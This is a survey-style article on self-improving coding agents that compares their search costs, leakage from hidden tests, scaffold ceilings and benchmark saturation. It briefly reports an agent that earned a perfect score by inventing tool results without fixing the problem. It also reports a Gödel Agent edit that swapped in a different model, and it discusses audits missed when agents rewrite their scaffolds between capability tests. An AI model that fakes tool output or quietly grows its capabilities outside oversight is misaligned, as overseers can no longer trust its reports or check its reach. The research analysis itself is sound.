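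The code is worth reading because scores can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues ran a side experiment on invented tool use, where a model makes up the results of tools it never ran. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, while another scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvement.

Inspecting the code is less useful for detecting indirect help. o1 could see from the hidden tests exactly why a fix had failed, so its diagnoses were probably better than they would have been from the log alone. Even completely general features can therefore result partly from information that a developer running such a system on new bugs would not have. Repeating the run with the tests hidden from o1 would show how much they helped.

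The transfer results only partly address this concern. The model swaps on SWE-bench reused the same tasks, so they cannot rule out leakage. The same scaffold's gain on Polyglot is better evidence against leakage, since hidden tests for Django bugs contain no answers to Polyglot exercises. But the gain does not show that the search could have found the same features without the hidden tests.

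## What the runs cost and what else the money could buy

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Robeyns and colleagues paid about $7,000 in model fees for 15 rounds of the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Most of that money went on testing new agents rather than writing them, and two systems from 2026 cut testing enough to bring the cost of a search down to $150 or less. A search may not be the best use of the money, though. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that trying each task several times did better than one such search with the same number of attempts.

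### Where the money went

Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, or $5.83 a task. If all 80 children attempted the first 10 tasks and the 41 working ones attempted 50 more, the bill was

(80 × 10 + 41 × 50) × $5.83 ≈ $16,600

By this estimate, testing accounts for three-quarters of the total cost. The estimate may be a little high, because a broken child agent can fail quickly and cheaply. The same calculation gives $12,250 for the fixed-modifier run, which had about 26 working children, and that is more than the $10,000 reported for the whole run. If broken children cost nothing to test, the two estimates fall to about $14,400 and $9,100. Testing a strong agent on the last 140 tasks added about $820 each time, so testing makes up most of the cost under either assumption.

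On Polyglot, 60 tasks with o3-mini cost $5, 70 times less than on SWE-bench. Even if all 80 children had attempted all 60 tasks, testing would have cost $400, plus the cost of Claude's edits. The lower cost probably explains why the Polyglot run has three repetitions and the SWE-bench run has none.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent's bill looks similar. Testing its 16 versions cost an average of $2.02 per problem. Two of its four benchmarks had 50 problems each. If the other two were the same size, testing every version accounted for about $6,500 of the $7,000 bill.

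The Gödel Agent cost far less to run. Validating once per iteration takes 3,840 questions over a full 30-iteration cycle, but each is a short question to GPT-3.5 rather than a long session in a repository, so it was practical to repeat the optimisation 100 times.

### What the finished agent costs to run

The search is a one-time expense, but running the evolved agent also costs money. Zhang and colleagues say their better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

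Suppose the starting agent costs c per task and solves 20% of tasks, so each solved task costs 5c. The best agent solves 50%, so it is cheaper per solved task only if it costs less than 2.5c per task. It might cost more than that, since it can make up to three attempts.

The search adds $22 per issue if the agent handles 1,000 issues, and 22 cents if it handles 100,000. A large company could easily recover the cost of the search, provided the scaffold is still useful when the next model comes out.

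Evolved agents don't have to be more expensive. Robeyns and colleagues included cost in the utility their search maximised, and their last version cost $1.70 per problem, down from $1.91 for the first.

### A judge that reads the code

In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) found that writing a new agent cost $0.12 in their Polyglot setup, while testing it on 50 exercises cost $6. Their system, SIFT, runs a cheaper check before testing. A language model reads the full source code of the new agent and of one older agent, and predicts which is better. The model is given no benchmark tasks or results.

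Each new agent goes through up to ten such comparisons, at about 4 cents each. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for every agent, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from pairwise results:

P(i beats j) = θ(i) / (θ(i) + θ(j))

An agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths are fitted to all the comparisons at once, so the system can rank two agents that never met. It then draws parents with

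weight = e^(−α × judge rank − β × score rank) / (1 + times chosen)^η

where α, β and η set how much each part counts. A promising agent can become a parent while its own test is still waiting to run. Until the result arrives, it borrows its parent's score.

The score on all of Polyglot rose from 14.2% to 35.1% with o3-mini solving the exercises and GPT-5.4 as the judge, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The paper gives the cost of the search as $87 in one place and $150 in another, both very small amounts.

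The judge accounts for only part of the improvement. GPT-5 mini made the edits, whereas the original system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a SIFT run without a judge still reached 29.8%. The score with the judge was 5 points higher, a difference of 12 exercises or about 1.2 standard errors, though all four runs with the judge beat the one without. Fu and colleagues also found that most of the speed-up came from running edits and tests in parallel.

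The better evidence for the judge comes from Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. During the search, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks and the judge's choice solved 18. Fu and colleagues then tested both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The judge's choice averaged 36.7%, while the top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%, so its lead in the search had been luck. The top scorer's main new feature was a checking step that was switched off by default, and its new shell tool lost its state between calls despite being presented as persistent. The judge had identified both problems from the code.

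The savings have drawbacks. The judge in the best runs is a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so the agent isn't improving entirely on its own. A weaker judge, GPT-5, ranked the whole archive about equally well but ordered its own top five no better than chance. A single strength score also can't represent an agent that has become better at long debugging sessions but worse at small fixes. The search still needs real tests to confirm its winners.

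### A search with no task scores

ELITE, a system by Ren and colleagues, doesn't use task scores. In each of ten rounds, it builds seven separate improvements in copies of the parent agent and merges the compatible ones into a fresh copy. Automatic checks discard any copy that doesn't compile, doesn't load its tools or changes forbidden files. The merged agent replaces the parent only if it passes these checks and a few short trial runs.

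In one round, a copy had learned to report a command's exit code but hung when the output was long. Another could read long output but left out the exit code. The merged tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct exit code.

The table gives averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All the searches started from the same agent. The two older systems used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. The other two benchmarks, with 50 tasks each, were new to every system.

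| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 | 43 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 | 16 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 | 5 |

ELITE scored 1 to 3 points lower on the search tasks but higher on the other two benchmarks, where the older systems had gained almost nothing. It led by only a few tasks there, but its worst run beat either rival's best run on both benchmarks. An agent that never sees a task score has less opportunity to adapt to particular tasks.

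The times are less comparable than the scores because ELITE could build seven copies at once, while the Darwin Gödel Machine modified one agent at a time. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the computing budgets were not matched.

ELITE loses the ability to detect mistakes. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed afterwards, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score, and the system continued from the worse agent each time. Selecting by score also finds better agents for the tasks at hand. When Ren and colleagues tested all seven copies on 30 of the tasks and kept the best instead of merging, the final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though it did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started from a much lower score, ELITE finished 4.4 points behind the Darwin Gödel Machine but cost $20 rather than $125.

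The automatic checks are essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the agent they had started from.

The starting agent was also easier to improve because it had weaknesses to fix. In the first round that produced an accepted update, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, although each had a different edit. Almost any sensible rewrite seems to have removed some weakness. A harder test began with mini-SWE-agent, an established scaffold, and the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5. Over the same three benchmarks, solved tasks rose from 114 to 128 out of 160, an increase of about 1.8 standard errors.

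### Five attempts at each task

A search tries the same tasks repeatedly, so some of its gain may come just from having many attempts. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine) tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave every method five attempts per task and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Their search method was Agentic Harness Engineering, which revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round of attempts. They switched off the part that looks for ready-made scaffolds elsewhere.

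| Use of the attempts | Without the benchmark's tests | With the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the model has to choose among its own answers or submit the last one. In the second, the methods can use the benchmark's tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

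The evolved scaffold came last of the four five-attempt methods in both columns. Without the tests, it scored slightly lower than the scaffold it started from. With the tests, it scored 79.0% with five attempts but only 69.7% with one, so most of the gain came from having five tries. The budget counts attempts at tasks but not the work of editing the scaffold, so if anything it favoured the search.

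Repeated attempts are less useful in practice than the second column suggests, because a developer with a new bug has no hidden test to pick out the one good fix in five. They also cost five times as much on every future task, whereas a good scaffold can be reused at no extra cost.

That advantage depends on the scaffold working on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. A test on 34 tasks could have missed a gain of a few points, but a gain as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points would have been obvious.

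The result doesn't transfer directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for 80 iterations and started from a scaffold that held its model back. Here the starting scaffold had only a shell, which seems to be nearly all these newer models need for such tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not run a matching control for their 2025 experiment. At $5.83 each, $22,000 buys about 3,800 attempts by the starting agent, or 19 at each of the 200 tasks.

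The result was the opposite in games. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed scaffold with one the agent could revise during play, using the 25 public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules by playing. They allowed 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed scaffold and 77.5 with the editable one, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2. The agents wrote tools for the game they were playing, such as one that compares two frames. On five longer strategy and simulation games, the gains were 6 and 4 points.

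These games favour rewriting more than bug fixing does, because they give constant feedback and are unfamiliar, so the model has no ready-made method. But the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a search can produce one good scaffold for general use. Better models may also make the effort unnecessary. The fixed scaffold was a cut-down version of VISTA, a human-designed scaffold whose makers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

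### The same money spent on an engineer

Zhang and colleagues argue that their search may compare well with human labour, since the companies behind the leading coding agents pay full-time experts to build them. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $22,000 buys 220 hours, or five and a half 40-hour weeks.

None of these studies compares an engineer with a search on an equal budget, but the available comparisons don't favour the search. Anthropic's two-tool scaffold had already reached 49% with the same model, and its design was free to copy. Lewis, working alone, got a large gain under a tight context window just by changing how a scaffold handles long transcripts and repeated steps.

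An engineer would also run into limits. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated each combination. Switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as repeating the run. Where they could bound the difference between two scaffolds, it was 2 to 5 points. Exceptions included OpenCode trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. Costs differed more, by up to three or four times with some models. Someone who already has a good scaffold may therefore gain more from cutting costs than from trying to raise the score, whether a person or an agent does the work.

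### Falling prices

Zhang and colleagues expect searches like theirs to become cheaper as models improve and computing costs fall, and they note that training language models was also very expensive at first. They also argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheap one that stalls. That argument depends on the improvement continuing, and they leave open whether a longer run would have gained more.

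When Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2026, 810 task attempts and all the edits cost $45, or less than 6 cents per attempt. In the original run, testing alone cost $5.83 per attempt, on an easier benchmark. The newer search made about 25 modifications instead of 80, but the cost per attempt still fell about a hundredfold.

Cheaper models make the missing controls affordable. At $45 a run, five repetitions of the full system and five of each reduced version would cost less than $1,000. It's still unclear which use of the money is best, because cheaper models also reduce the cost of repeated attempts.

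## How far a better scaffold can take an unchanged model

There is a limit to how much an agent can improve by rewriting its scaffold while its model stays the same, but nobody has measured that limit for any particular model. The best models of 2026 solve over 95% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with just a shell, so a better scaffold can add almost nothing there. On unfamiliar puzzle games, the setup can still change a leading model's score by 30 points.

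### Why the gains must shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, start from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent's quality starts at V(0), can never exceed a ceiling B, and rises by η(t) in round t. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ B − V(0)

If an agent's gains continue forever but their total is finite, they must shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% can have at most 40 rounds that each add a full percentage point.

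In this argument, the system consists of frozen weights W and a scaffold that can change. The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a new scaffold can make new solutions reachable while W stays the same. For example, an agent might write and keep a script that runs tests in isolation, so that it can check patches it couldn't check before. The second is that each W has a best possible quality, V*(W), which no scaffold the model can build will exceed. It follows that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the model can raise this limit.

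The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified the algebra with the proof checker Lean, but they stress that neither assumption is a theorem. A benchmark always has some ceiling, since no score can exceed 100%. It would be more useful to know how far below 100% V*(W) lies, but the argument gives no way to calculate that.

Measuring how far a better scaffold can take an unchanged model requires a rule about what counts as the scaffold. The unrestricted Gödel Agent made a small edit to its code so that GPT-4o answered the questions. The edit changed only code, but it replaced the model.

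Even with a ceiling, gains can arrive suddenly. An agent could stall for 30 rounds, then write one good tool and gain 20 points. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want safety auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new capability tests around training, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold between tests could become more capable without anyone checking. Tracking the scaffold would produce false alarms, though, because an agent's performance may level off even while its reach keeps growing.

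### Boosting, and thirty agents that fail together

The argument grew out of a comparison with boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors. Boosting trains them one after another, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier predictors got wrong, and then lets them all vote. If each predictor is right on at least a share 1/2 + γ of the reweighted examples, the vote's error on the training examples after T rounds is at most

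e^(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1, which means being right 60% of the time, the error falls to 10% after about 115 rounds.

A coding agent that revises its own draft resembles boosting, since each patch corrects part of the remaining error. But the agent overwrites the old draft, while boosting keeps every predictor for the vote. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail on the same tasks, and a vote can't correct failures they share. The argument that an unchanged model limits what a scaffold can achieve doesn't depend on this comparison.

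The formula also limits how long consulting the same agents again remains useful. If their best weighted vote fails 10% of the tasks, they cannot all keep a 10-point edge for more than about 115 rounds.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how often agents fail together, using mini-SWE-agent on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They paired two Claude models with three kinds of feedback on earlier attempts and ran each of the six configurations five times, for 30 agents in total. A task counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. On 23 of the tasks (42%), a majority of the agents failed, and every round had at least one task that none of them solved.

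The 42% depends heavily on the mix of models. Fifteen agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and solved 44–49% of the tasks, while fifteen ran on Claude Sonnet and solved 85–89%. If every Haiku agent fails a task, the vote fails even when every Sonnet agent solves it. A vote among the Sonnet agents alone would probably fail far fewer tasks.

Most of the 23 tasks are within the models' reach, because the average Sonnet agent failed only about six to eight of the 55. If a reliable test can identify a correct fix, one success among 30 attempts is enough. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer on a single task cannot beat the best agent's ceiling. Across a benchmark, however, different agents can succeed on different tasks, so the best answers together can beat any single agent. They acknowledge that two models from one company are a weak test of diversity.

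### The experiment that would test the argument

The same runs leveled off. With Sonnet, the average gain was 15.6 points in the first round of revision, 6.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. But each run stopped once a task passed, so later rounds had fewer tasks left to improve, and those tasks were harder.

Data from real development work is similarly hard to interpret. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company, the amount of changed code tended to fall from commit to commit. It also fell in 9,395 sessions that human programmers completed before AI tools. People usually make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the decline is not evidence of a ceiling.

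Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment, which they have not run. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. No tools.
2. The ability to run tests.
3. Code search as well.
4. The ability to write new tools during a run and keep them.

Every scaffold would get the same tasks and complete every round. The main measurement would be coverage, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If a richer scaffold has higher coverage at the same k, it probably lets the model solve new tasks. If coverage stays flat, the first assumption fails for these scaffolds.

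Existing experiments on self-editing agents can't replace this one, because they report scores, and a score can rise when the agent solves new tasks or when it solves the same tasks more reliably.

### A system that did worse than one of its parts

Robeyns and colleagues reached a limit when they moved the Self-Improving Coding Agent from programming to two sets of exam questions, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (a difficult subset of GPQA), where its scores barely improved. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini alone gets 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 83%. The full agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its main model and o3-mini as its reasoning sub-agent, averaged 76%.

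In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that components meant to encourage careful reasoning interrupted the reasoning o3-mini already does by itself. The model may also have used less effort inside the agent, which would explain part of the gap.

Robeyns and colleagues take the result as a sign that scaffold changes alone can achieve only so much, and they suggest training models together with their scaffolds. But the 76% their search reached can't have been the most these models could score. A scaffold that forwarded every question to o3-mini at high effort and returned the answer would have scored about 83%, so the search missed at least 7 points that a better scaffold could have gained.

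A better scaffold had less room to raise scores on exam questions than on programming tasks. Even a perfect one could have added only 17 points to the average o3-mini scored on its own. An exam question also fits in a single prompt, whereas a model without tools can't open the files of a repository.

### Two results on the Game of 24

The Gödel Agent's performance also levelled off in the Game of 24. Yin and colleagues found that when the agent started from a weaker policy, it had more room to improve, made more changes and took longer to converge, but never outperformed Tree of Thoughts.

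In several runs, the agent kept a language model as the solver and refined the method around it. Checking the model's answers with code added more than 10%, and retrying with additional data added more than 15%.

In another run, however, the agent replaced the model with a search program and reached 100%. The agents that stayed below Tree of Thoughts could have written the same program, since they were equally free to rewrite their code. They stopped at the limit of the approach they were refining, well below what their model could achieve.

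A plateau in a self-editing run is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. The search program doesn't show that the model could invent a new method, though, because exhaustive search is a textbook method. Yin and colleagues also suggest that an agent's code could become too complex for its model to understand, in which case the agent's own earlier edits would stop it from improving.

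### Tools that last for one task

In the systems discussed so far, a search produces a scaffold in advance. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, skip the search and let the agent build tools while it fixes a bug. Live-SWE-agent is mini-SWE-agent with two additions to its prompts. The opening prompt includes instructions for writing a tool as a script, and after every step the agent receives a message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent discards its tools at the end of the task.

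Some of the tools are general, such as one that edits files and, unlike the standard `sed` command, warns the model if the text to replace isn't there. Others suit a single bug, such as a program the agent wrote for a library catalogue to display records in MARC, a specialised format for bibliographic data.

The table compares the two scaffolds on all of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task.

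| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The largest gain, from 70.6% to 75.4%, comes from comparing two scaffolds with the same model. It doesn't measure improvement over time, because the agent starts each task from scratch. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* still counts Live-SWE-agent as self-evolving, because the agent can reuse a tool later in the same task.

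Each gain is between 1 and 1.7 standard errors. If the four comparisons are independent, the average gain of 3.7 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so the scaffold probably helps a little. However, Xia and colleagues reused published results for mini-SWE-agent, so differences in test setup could account for some of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the tools caused the gain. On 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored 62% without tools, 64% with tools but no reminder after each step, and 76% with both. It wrote about three tools per task with or without the reminder. Pausing to reflect may have helped by itself. A reminder that doesn't mention tools would test this. The 14-point gain is about three times as large as the gain on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks probably exaggerate the effect.

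Weak models can do worse when they are allowed to rewrite their own scaffolds. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. The Self-Taught Optimizer also made results worse with weaker models. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, but results on the full benchmark don't clearly support this, since Gemini 3 Pro gained exactly as much as GPT-5 mini.

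The Huxley-Gödel Machine ran 8,000 tests in its search for a better scaffold, and the result scored 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. With the same model, a scaffold with only a shell scores 59.8%, and Live-SWE-agent scores 63.0% without any search. The comparison is rough, but the three scores lie within about one standard error of each other. GPT-5 mini may be close to its limit for a single attempt, although the three scaffolds could also share the same gaps.

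### Fifteen tasks left on SWE-bench Verified

By September 2026, better models had made most of these differences irrelevant on this benchmark. In tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and six other models scored 95% or more, all using mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 70.6% in that scaffold a year earlier, so new models appear to have raised scores far more than on-the-fly tools did.

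Changes in the testing setup may have contributed to the rise. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores on its version of the benchmark improved significantly.

A score of 97% leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so even a perfect scaffold could add only 3 points. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible to solve fairly. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, are flawed, so Claude Opus 5 passes at least 10 flawed tasks. Either those flaws don't block a correct solution, or the model has seen the answers in training.

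Vals AI has archived its leaderboard, and OpenAI no longer uses the benchmark for frontier models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would also help show whether a self-edited scaffold had improved the agent's programming or its recall of known fixes.

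A harder benchmark solves only part of the problem. On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 43.6% for the human-designed SWE-agent, a gap of less than one standard error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

In Vals AI's tests, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, at 10 cents a task. In one of the Mendel Gödel Machine's transfer tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45% of 60 tasks from the same benchmark with the starting agent and 75% with the best evolved scaffold. The model versions and time limits may differ, but the 21-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and the evolved scaffold suggests that the evolved scaffold was still limiting the model's performance.

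### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A leading model's score on unfamiliar tasks can still depend heavily on its setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the previous version of the model, almost certainly not with the standard setup.

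The gap of nearly 30 points shows that 70.3% was not the model's ceiling, V*(W). A score in any one scaffold is only a lower bound on that ceiling, and here the bound was far too low. The gap is not evidence for self-rewriting, because the model did not design the adapted setup for itself during the test.

The closest evidence on self-editing in these games is still Claude Opus 4.8's 34-point gain when it could revise its scaffold during play. It wrote tools for one game at a time, much as Live-SWE-agent writes tools for one bug at a time.

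### Which parts models will absorb

Zhang and colleagues accept that better models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, and that some scaffold engineering may come to matter less. But they argue that a model can't internalise advanced tools, parallel workflows, external memory or proxy verification (checking work with a stand-in for the real test). They expect these parts to be essential for complex real-world tasks.

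The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits to its own scaffold include some that better models make unnecessary and some that are useful with any model. It added commands for viewing part of a file and replacing strings, but today's models manage well without them because they can do both through a shell. It also added a way to run a project's tests on candidate fixes, which something outside the model has to do however good the model is.

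Even a part that has to stay outside the model can be built during the task. Live-SWE-agent's tools are external programs that the model writes when it needs them. If models get better at this, there will be less reason to spend weeks searching for a scaffold in advance. Memory across tasks is harder to improvise, because something has to save the notes from one task and load them in the next. Xia and colleagues plan to let their agent carry useful tools and insights between tasks.

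Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system. They propose letting a future version rewrite its own training script and update the model, so that a frozen model would no longer limit it.
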